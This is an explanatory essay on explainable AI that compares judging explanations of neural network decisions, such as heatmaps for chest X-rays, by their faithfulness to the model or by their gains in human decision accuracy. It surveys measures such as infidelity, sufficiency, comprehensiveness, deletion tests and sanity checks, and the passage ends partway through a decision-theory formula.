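# Judging explanations of deep learning decisions by faithfulness or by gains in human accuracy

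## What is an explanation of a deep learning decision supposed to do?

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a modern system may have millions or billions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with known answers and adjusting each weight to reduce the error. Such systems now contribute to medical diagnoses, loan decisions and jail sentences, and the people who use them or live with the results often want to know why the system produced a particular output. An explanation is information that accompanies the output and is meant to show why the model produced it. The field that designs such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

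In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman complained that the field of explainable AI never did a good job of establishing what an explanation should do, so one technique after another became popular and then drew critiques of its blind spots. Three possible answers are that an explanation is valuable because it truly reports how the model reached its output, because people decide more accurately with it, or because it lets people inspect, review and correct the decision.

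### Why a visible calculation is still opaque

Anyone who has a neural network's file can inspect every step of its computation. When an image network processes a chest X-ray, it multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple threshold-like function and feeds the outcome to the next layer, until the last layer produces a single number. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training its makers have a complete description of the computation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights.

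Any explanation of a deep learning decision that a person can use is a selection, because the full account is too long to read. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but unbeatable Go would take so many that nobody knows the number, and any short selection from them would leave out a great deal that still matters. A trained image network is closer to Go. The full account of why it returned a risk of 0.7 for an X-ray runs to millions of multiplications, and a readable account has to omit nearly all of them. Much of the disagreement over explanations is about what the selection should preserve.

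Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity, a term Paul Humphreys introduced when discussing computer simulations. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts, Creel later distinguished between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how programmers implemented it in code, and how a particular run went, including its hardware and data. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) counts the training procedure for deep learning as transparent, since students in a first course write it themselves, and locates the opacity in the trained network, which is nonlinear and has an enormous number of dimensions. In a nonlinear function, a change to the input need not produce a proportional change in the output, so one cannot simply add up the effect of each pixel. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*,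 use "prediction opacity" to mean not knowing which real-world patterns the trained function encodes. In the X-ray network, for example, the weights have no labels to show whether some combination of them responds to the edge of a nodule or to a text marker on the film.

Researchers long believed that single neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a network, mix unrelated concepts, but this has lately become an open question again. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that most neurons have one readable job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, agree that a neuron in a language model rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, but they also report that single facts usually depend on many neurons. A pseudonymous forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already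 clean, part 1*, adds that the number of neurons behind each piece of output rises with model size. So even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, a physician would still need a person or program to pick out the few that mattered for her patient.

### One X-ray and four kinds of explanation

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) describe a physician who must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy. She has the patient's chest X-ray, a risk score from a computer vision model and an explanation of the score. Guo and colleagues assign a payoff of 1 to a biopsy that finds disease, 0 to a biopsy on a healthy patient, and a fixed value ε between 0 and 1 to forgoing the biopsy, in which case nobody learns whether the patient had the disease. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an expected payoff of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so she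 should order it when *p* exceeds ε.

If ε = 0.5, the value they use for demonstration, and the risk score is 0.7, she should go ahead, provided that the score is a good guide to *p* for this patient. She cannot take that for granted, because the model may be wrong, and she may have learned things from examining the patient that were not among its inputs.

The kind of explanation determines what she sees beside the score. Feature attribution rates each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the result is usually a heatmap, a coloured layer over the X-ray that is brightest where the pixels supposedly counted most. Two popular methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained, and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

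A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. For example, if the shadow in the upper right lung had been half the size, the score would have fallen below 0.5. Explanation by similar examples shows another patient's X-ray next to this one, typically the nearest case in the archive to which the model gave the same label. Guo and colleagues also consider the nearest case with a different label, which is in effect a counterfactual from a real patient. A written rationale gives reasons in a sentence or two, much like a radiologist's note, and might read "an irregular mass in the upper right lung, suspicious for malignancy."

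### Three standards for the same heatmap

Suppose that the physician gets a heatmap, and that it glows over a dense patch in the upper right lung.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did, so the heatmap is faithful only if the patch it highlights drove the score. Suppose the network instead relied on a text marker in the corner of the film, because the marker went with sicker patients in its training data. The heatmap is then unfaithful, even if a biopsy finds a tumour exactly where it glowed. Researchers test faithfulness by comparing the heatmap with the network's behaviour, for example by blanking out the patch and seeing how the score changes.

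Guo and colleagues use a different standard, writing that explanations "are valuable insofar as they improve an agent's expected decision performance." On this view, researchers should test whether physicians who see the heatmap send the right patients to biopsy more often than physicians who see only the score, or than some other baseline the researcher names. The difference is the accuracy gain. It can only be measured over many decisions, and it depends on the reader as much as on the heatmap. Because a program computes the heatmap from the X-ray and the score, the heatmap contains no new information about the patient. It can help only by getting the physician to make better use of the information she already has.

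The standard of review goes back to a remark by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether the reasoning is sound, including on criteria such as safety or discrimination that nobody has quantified. A structured review tests each stated reason against the record in a set order, then accepts the decision, corrects it or refers it to someone more senior. A commenter on Hullman's post made a practical argument for review, that a radiologist who is responsible for the consequences may reasonably refuse a tool whose output she can only accept or reject, however good its statistics, and might accept one that she can review, even if her decisions with it were somewhat less accurate.

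By that measure heatmaps do rather poorly, whether or not they are true. In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) analysed the heatmaps that accompany predictions of brain tumour grade. Such a heatmap shows only a highlighted region and a prediction. The doctor has to supply the two steps that connect them, namely that the region shows tumour enhancement and that enhancement is a sign of a high-grade tumour. A reviewer would want to test those two steps. A written rationale is better suited to this because it states the finding and the inference from it, though the finding it states may not be the one the network used.

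### Plausibility, and two senses of accuracy

A heatmap over a lung mass looks right to a physician because that is where she would have looked herself. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this quality plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and notes that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. The paper's example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations and then attached to a model. It will produce convincing reasons, with no guarantee that the model decided on those grounds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution methods can also produce plausible-looking explanations, even for untrained networks with random weights.

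Jacovi and Goldberg thought the confusion was dangerous. A judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be in the worst position, because she wrongly believes she knows the grounds for the prediction. Jin and colleagues trace the danger to the habit of trusting a decision when its explanation is sensible. This works well between people, because a person's sensible explanation tends to go with a sensible decision, but the same can't be assumed of a machine unless someone has checked.

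Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, a text classifier comes with an explanation system that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the outputs with meaningful words highlighted and make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as a report of what the classifier did. They concede that the case is extreme, but it shows that an accuracy gain and faithfulness are different properties which need different tests.

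"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. Model accuracy is how often the model's output is correct, and decision accuracy is how often the final decision is correct when a person makes it, possibly using the model. A heatmap added after the network has computed its score can change what the physician does next, but not model accuracy. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "decision accuracy" for what is called model accuracy here, and "explanation accuracy" for faithfulness. The report also makes the point that a wrong output can have a faithful explanation. If the 0.7 was a mistake and a faithful heatmap highlights the text marker in the corner, the physician learns that the network relied on the marker, which she badly needed to know.

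### Where the disagreement began

Much of the present dispute goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme for testing explanations, which has three levels that differ in realism and cost.

Application-grounded evaluation, the top level, tests explanations with real people doing the real task. For the X-ray model, this means physicians making biopsy decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to include, as an important baseline, how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can stand in for scarce specialists. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. The prediction task measures simulatability. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses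 no people and instead computes a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for quality.

The original scheme treated the simpler tests as stand-ins for the most demanding one. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought a proxy was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, and they listed matching proxies to applications as an open problem. Four years later, the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) described functionally-grounded evaluation as a check on how well the explanation reflects the model. This is a real shift, because a proxy such as sparsity was worth having only because it might help a reader, whereas a true report of the model's workings seems worth having for itself.

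The two camps could end up arguing about different things. Guo and colleagues class faithfulness as a proxy and object that such proxies are only weakly connected to the purposes explanations serve in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg accept measuring user performance for some purposes but consider it irrelevant to faithfulness. The scheme has no separate level for reviewing decisions, but review can still fit within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give better identification of errors as one possible end-task, and when someone's job is to check decisions, checking them is the real task.

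### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who wants the explanation. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists several groups who use explanations, including model developers, regulators, people who work with the outputs, and people affected by them.

The decision-maker, here the physician, has a few minutes for one patient and mostly wants to know when not to rely on the score. Liao and colleagues suggest that such a user may accept a less faithful explanation if it is compact enough to take in. A developer debugging the network has hours and would accept a more complex explanation if it is more faithful. If the model relies on text markers, a tidy heatmap over the lungs hides the fault the developer is looking for. An auditor from a regulator or the hospital cares less about one X-ray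 than about whether the model treats groups of patients differently across thousands of X-rays, and whether its use complies with the rules.

The person affected by a decision usually has the least information about it, and may have the most at stake. In Hullman's example, a bank has refused someone a loan, and the applicant must decide whether it is worth the effort to change something and apply again. A counterfactual serves that purpose well. An applicant who thinks the refusal was wrong wants contestability, the ability to challenge the decision and have it changed, which requires reasons specific enough to dispute.

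People in any role may want different things from an explanation at different times, a point Liao and colleagues take from earlier work by Suresh and others. A physician who wanted a quick cue before ordering a biopsy may need a full account of what the model relied on if the patient later files a complaint.

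## How is faithfulness to the model measured?

Most tests of faithfulness are variations on blanking out the part of the input that an explanation highlights and measuring how the model's score changes. They differ in what the researcher removes, what replaces it and what result counts as a pass, and these differences can change whether an explanation passes.

### Three measures

In the formulas below, *s*(*x*) is the model's score for an input *x*. For a classifier, it is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full input, even when *x* is an altered version of that input.

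Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity, a measure for feature attributions that treats them as predictions. Suppose a heatmap gives the dense patch in the lung 0.3 and the text marker 0.1. Then blanking out the patch should lower the score by 0.3, and blanking out both should lower it by 0.4. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the change that actually happens:

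infidelity = E[(φ · *I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions and *I* is the alteration to the input, drawn at random from a chosen collection. The product φ · *I* multiplies each attribution by the size of the alteration to its feature and adds up the results. E is the average over many draws. A lower score is better, and a score of zero means the attributions predicted every change in the model's output exactly.

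The other two measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. They suit explanations that pick out a part *R* of the input, such as a few words of a film review, as the part that mattered:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

Sufficiency is how much the score drops when the model gets only the selected words. Lower is better, despite the name, because a small drop means those words were nearly enough by themselves. Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. A negative value means the model became more confident without the words that were supposed to explain its output.

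An attribution method scores every word instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and averaged the results. On film reviews, a random ordering of the words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME did much better, with a higher comprehensiveness (0.187) and a lower sufficiency (0.093). Attention weights, which the network uses to mix information from different words, scored between the two on both measures. But attention matched the passages that human annotators had marked more closely than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match), so it was more plausible than LIME but less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

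### One model, two opposite rankings

Consider a text of three words, A, B and C, and a model that gives these scores when some of the words are missing:

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 |
| B and C | 0.93 |
| A and B | 0.72 |
| A | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 |

One explanation selects A as the word that mattered and another selects C. A is better by sufficiency, because the model's output falls by 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 when only A is kept and by 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 when only C is kept. C is better by comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the output by 0.95 − 0.72 = 0.23, while deleting A lowers it by only 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02.

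Neither measurement is faulty. The results arise because A and B are near-substitutes, as "superb" and "excellent" might be in a film review. When A is deleted, B has almost the same effect, so the model's output barely changes. When A is present, B adds only 0.02. C has an effect that neither A nor B can produce, but on its own it moves the output only a little.

Infidelity has the same difficulty in another form. Suppose that deleting B alone also lowers the model's output by 0.02. If the researcher deletes one word at a time, the attributions 0.02, 0.02 and 0.23 have an infidelity of zero. If she deletes A and B together, the attributions imply a fall of 0.04, but the real fall is 0.65. No three attributions would have zero infidelity on both tests, since the first requires A and B to have 0.02 each and the second requires them to add up to 0.65.

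An explanation's infidelity depends on which alterations are counted. Yeh and colleagues proved that different choices make different methods optimal. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For setting one feature at a time to zero, the best is occlusion, which records how much the score drops each time. For groups of features chosen at random in a particular way, the best is the Shapley values that SHAP estimates.

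Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which all three measures conflict. Their model has four features and a score of 20 for the full input, and they compared three attributions of that one output:

| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
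|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on exactly one measure. The model isn't a freak, either, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

### Incomplete concept or unreliable instruments?

According to Shanklin and colleagues, a faithfulness measure consists of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts as agreement with the explanation, and how to combine the results into one number. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in the first two. Sufficiency keeps only the selected words and counts a small drop in the predicted probability as agreement, while comprehensiveness removes those words and counts a large drop as agreement.

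The third choice can determine whether an explanation scores well or badly. Infidelity takes the mean of the squared errors. Faithfulness correlation, a related measure, deletes random groups of features and takes the correlation between the predicted and actual drops. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but gives a previously perfect explanation a very high infidelity. Whether that is a defect depends on whether people will read the attributions as amounts or only as an order of importance.

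Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified concept. An explanation must make a definite claim to be accurate, and highlighting a word doesn't make one. Highlighting A could stand for either of two claims about the model, that the score depended on A, which is nearly false in the example above, or that A was enough for most of the score, which is roughly true. They argue that the choice between these claims must be justified by how the explanation will be used, and they try this out on the reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit.

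The right measure can depend on how the explanation will be used, as the X-ray network shows. Suppose the network can recognise films from a ward with sicker patients by the text marker or, equally well, by a scanner's border. Comprehensiveness is the right measure for a hospital that plans to crop out the markers and wants to know how the score will change without them. Sufficiency is better for a developer looking for shortcuts. The marker has low comprehensiveness because the network can use the border instead, but a high score from the marker alone would reveal the shortcut.

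Others think the metrics are bad. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which found some of the measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios." *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which concerns systems for health and well-being, reports that none of ten metrics achieved perfect results and concludes that fidelity may not yet be usable in practice. Perfection is a strict standard, but the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a more damaging result, in which Fake-CAM, a heatmap that Poppi and colleagues deliberately designed to be absurd, outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

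Each side seems right about different disagreements. Better instruments would not remove the conflict over A and C, because both numbers are correct. But when a nonsensical heatmap gets a top score, it is hard to believe that the score measures some other legitimate property. Shanklin and colleagues accept that measurement error exists, and they leave open whether the choice of replacement for deleted features is part of the concept or part of the instrument.

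Their evidence that the eight measures share one idea of accuracy is also somewhat circular, because their framework admits only measures that depend on the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. A researcher who thinks a faithful explanation must match the steps inside the network has a different concept of faithfulness, and the framework would have excluded any measure based on it.

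### Deleting things makes strange inputs

A network trained only on complete X-rays has had no training images with a grey square in the middle of the lung. If its score falls when the square is added, the cause may be the loss of the patch or the unfamiliarity of the image.

The second effect can be large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the first network could not use it in that form.

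In the deletion test, a researcher replaces an image's pixels with a filler, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important. The faster the model's score falls, the better the heatmap is judged to be. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images, with fillers that included black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the filler, so someone could look for a filler that favoured a particular method.

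They also proved that the problem arises even in linear models, which are transparent. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the first feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and the second has a weight of 1 and a value of 5, setting them to zero one at a time lowers the score by 3 and 5, so the second matters more. Adding the same kind of random noise to each feature instead shifts the score in proportion to the weight alone, so the first matters more. The best explanation is therefore the gradient multiplied by the input when features are set to zero, but the plain gradient when noise is added.

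An ideal filler would remove the information and leave an ordinary-looking image. None of the fillers that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and with most of them, the network still confidently named a class when the image was all filler. The insertion test, which starts from filler and restores the important pixels first, gave steadier rankings. But 80 per cent of its score accumulated while the images were still far from anything in the training data, so the steadiness may only mean that every method faced the same odd conditions. Picard and colleagues propose computing a filler for each network, an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output. This reduces the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image ordinary-looking, but doesn't eliminate it.

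### Retraining and known answers

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks as most important from every training and test image, trains a network from scratch on what remains and measures its accuracy. They trained five networks for each attribution method and each level of deletion. If the attribution method found the pixels that carried the information, even a network trained without them should do badly.

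Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first, and deleted them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look rather good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

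On photographs, three popular methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) identified the informative pixels no better than a random ranking did. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many estimates from noisy copies of the image, did far better.

It is less clear whether ROAR measures faithfulness, because the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explained. If the original X-ray network relied on the text marker, a perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight the marker. But a network retrained on images without the marker can learn to use the lungs instead and lose little accuracy, so the faithful heatmap would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a loss and recommend testing at several levels of deletion, since accuracy would drop sharply once all the substitutes were gone. Even so, ROAR is better evidence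 about which pixels carry information for the task than about which ones a given network used.

Another way to avoid the problem is to create cases where the right explanation is known in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this for simple black-and-white images, time series and tables, and compares each method's importance map with the known answer. This comparison still requires choosing a metric, and the framework uses three. Such tests can expose a method that fails when the answer is obvious, but success on simple images is weak evidence that a method will work on chest X-rays.

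### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

A much cruder check needs no deletion. If a heatmap reflects what a network learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise the answers, and compared the heatmaps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

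When the researchers scrambled the network, the heatmaps changed for plain gradients and for GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and from a hybrid of it with GradCAM barely changed, however much of the network they scrambled. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without having learned anything. An outline of a bird looks like a very plausible explanation for the label "bird", even if it barely depends on the network. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explained nothing about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

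The paper was very influential, and some researchers began to use the check to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed why that is a mistake. The check scores a method higher when its heatmaps before and after scrambling are less similar, and two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity. A method that produced random noise would therefore rank near the top. Gradient maps are notoriously noisy, which may explain part of their good results.

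A poor result also doesn't always mean that a method ignores the network. When only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers still respond to some parts of an image and not to others. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap must leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found that in networks with shortcuts that carry signals past a layer, even the output scores stayed similar after they randomised a layer. Guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' check, but it beat three gradient-based methods when Binder and colleagues covered up image regions and measured the effect on the score.

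*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. Its images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a heatmap that traced every outline would be visibly wrong. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on what the network learned. If a heatmap stays the same when every weight is random, there is serious reason to doubt it. The check takes so little compute that it can be run first, but passing it is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

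### Several explanations of one output

Data scientists often encounter the problem of faithfulness when two explanation methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first explanation and against it in the second.

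Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they listed the 11 words each method ranked most important. For most pairs of methods, under 10 per cent of these words appeared in the same position on both lists. Agreement was both highest and lowest on images. When LIME and a version of SHAP scored whole regions of a picture, they put about 85 per cent of the top regions in the same position. When integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

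Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. Suppose a model gives applicants with more income a higher chance of a loan, and one applicant's income is below average. The gradient for income is positive because a little more would raise her chance, but her income's contribution compared with an average applicant is negative because it lowered her score. The reversed sign in the bankruptcy case may have arisen this way, though a person looking at two bar charts can't tell. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, since LIME and SHAP both rely on altered inputs and could share an error.

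In practice, few users know which question their tool answers. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve such conflicts. In 86 per cent of responses, the practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

### Interventions inside the network

The tests so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the weights can also change the activity inside the network. Suppose the explanation is that a certain group of neurons detects the text marker and raises the risk score. If so, the score should fall when a researcher runs the network on a film with a marker and sets the group's activity to zero. She can also record the group's activity on the marked film and copy it into a run on an unmarked one, a technique known as activation patching, and the score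 should rise.

Switching off neurons comes closer to what many people mean by faithfulness, since it tests a claim about the computation and leaves the picture intact. But the earlier difficulties also apply to neurons. Forcing a neuron to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Another group of neurons may carry the same information, just as B did for A, in which case switching off the first group shows little. Shone and Dunlap's observation that single facts usually depend on many neurons suggests that this will be common.

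Claims about the inside of a network may also hold for some inputs but not others. One family of methods learns a "dictionary" of directions, each a pattern of activity across many neurons, and describes any internal state as a combination of a few of them. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that when the inputs change, for example from one language to another, the model begins to use directions that the dictionary doesn't cover well, and explanations based on the old entries become less faithful. The paper realigns the dictionary by a direct calculation. Across several language models, this worked as well as or better than retraining the dictionary on the new inputs. The hospital therefore can't assume that explanations tested on films from one scanner will be faithful for films from another.

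### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against relying on explanations of black box models when the stakes are high. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, she reasons, it would equal that model. Nobody would then need the original, and it would have been interpretable all along. Any explanation of a true black box must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. She recommends building models that people can read in the first place.

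The argument is sound if an explanation is what Rudin means by one, a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If that second model matched the original on every input, the two would be identical as far as their outputs go. But many explanations aren't models. For example, the statement "Deleting word A lowers the score by 0.02" leaves out nearly everything about the three-word model, yet it is completely true.

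A second reply is that explanations are inaccurate but can still be useful. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes explanations as inherently simplified and potentially imprecise approximations, which should come as close to the computation as possible. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Many useful scientific accounts are not strictly true. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, a deliberate falsehood that philosophers call an idealisation, and it predicts the pressure in a tyre very well. The idealisation works because physicists know roughly when the law becomes inaccurate, which is at high pressures and low temperatures.

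Rudin argues against settling for a "good enough" explanation model. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are which can trust neither model. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a judge's software could compare the two models' outputs in every case and withhold the explanation whenever they differ.

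Her next point is stronger because it concerns the cases where the two models agree. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin describes, so an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. The judge would then read that the defendant is high-risk because he is black, although the original model never used race as an input. Agreement between the models' outputs is therefore no evidence that they reach them for the same reasons, even if the agreement is 100 per cent rather than 90.

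The tests in this section can catch that error. Race isn't an input, so altering it doesn't change the score, and its comprehensiveness is zero. But catching one error isn't enough to support the reply from idealisation, which depends on knowing where an explanation breaks down, as physicists do for gases. The problems with fillers, substitutes and new kinds of input suggest that nobody knows this yet for most heatmaps.

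An accurate explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Both may correctly show where the network found its evidence without explaining why it classified the photograph as a dog.

Some systems partly resemble the models that Rudin wants. DeYoung and colleagues included several in which one network selects passages from a text and a second network answers from those passages alone. They regarded the selected passages as faithful by construction and didn't score them for faithfulness. The design guarantees that the second network received only those passages, but it doesn't show how the network got from them to its answer.

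## What counts as a gain in decision accuracy?

Researchers can measure how an explanation changes people's decisions, whether or not the explanation is faithful. They compare the performance of people who have the explanation with a baseline level of performance. The choice of baseline can determine whether a result counts as a success or a failure.

### One experiment, three verdicts

Suppose people alone make the right decision 70 per cent of the time, and a model alone is right 85 per cent of the time. People who see the model's output are right 80 per cent of the time, and people who see the output with an explanation are right 82 per cent of the time. People given the explanation are therefore 12 points more accurate than people alone and 2 points more accurate than people who see only the output, but 3 points less accurate than the model alone.

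Only a comparison with people who saw the output without the explanation, a baseline called AI-only support, isolates the explanation's effect. If the researcher assigned participants at random, the explanation is the only systematic difference between the two groups. Of the 12-point gain, 10 points came from the output alone. The 3-point loss is real, but it is a reason not to have a person make the decision, and it would have been larger without the explanation.

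The 12 points still matter to a hospital that plans to install the score and the heatmaps together. The 3-point loss matters if the hospital could let the model decide alone, which ethics or the law may rule out.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help. In every one, the model would have done better without the people. Three of them show the pattern:

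| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with model and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition prediction (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Comparing the table's first and last columns shows a large benefit. But no column shows how people did with the model's output alone, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit came from the explanations.

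Bansal and colleagues argued for a stricter target, human-AI synergy, in which a person and a system together outperform the better of the two alone. They reasoned that a rational developer would pair a person with a model only if the pairing added something. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to using synergy by itself as a gold standard. Synergy is a relative measure, so a team that is right 55 per cent of the time passes if each partner alone manages only 50, while a team at 97 per cent fails if the model alone reaches 98. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and effort it took. And a physician can't use it to decide whether to follow the score in front of her, because researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues would keep past synergy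 as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable.

AI-only support can show a bare label or a label with the model's confidence in it. Bansal and colleagues chose the label with confidence as the tougher comparison, since most models can produce a confidence score and it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. An explanation might improve accuracy over the bare label but not over the label with confidence.

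### What an ideal reasoner could get from a signal

A gain of 2 points is hard to interpret without knowing the largest gain possible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's framework, the source of the biopsy example, can be used to calculate that maximum before running an experiment. It is based on statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty.

The researcher first lists the available actions and the possible states of the world. In the biopsy case, the actions are to order a biopsy or not, and the states are disease or no disease. She then writes a utility function, which scores every pairing of an action with a state. Finally, she needs to know how often each state occurs and how often each signal occurs with each state. A signal is anything the decision-maker sees before acting, such as the X-ray, the risk score or the heatmap.

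The ideal reasoner in this framework knows all of these probabilities. On seeing a signal, it updates the probability of each state by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected score. Its average score when it sees the signal *V* is

R(*V*) = E_v[ max_a E[ u(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v* ] ]

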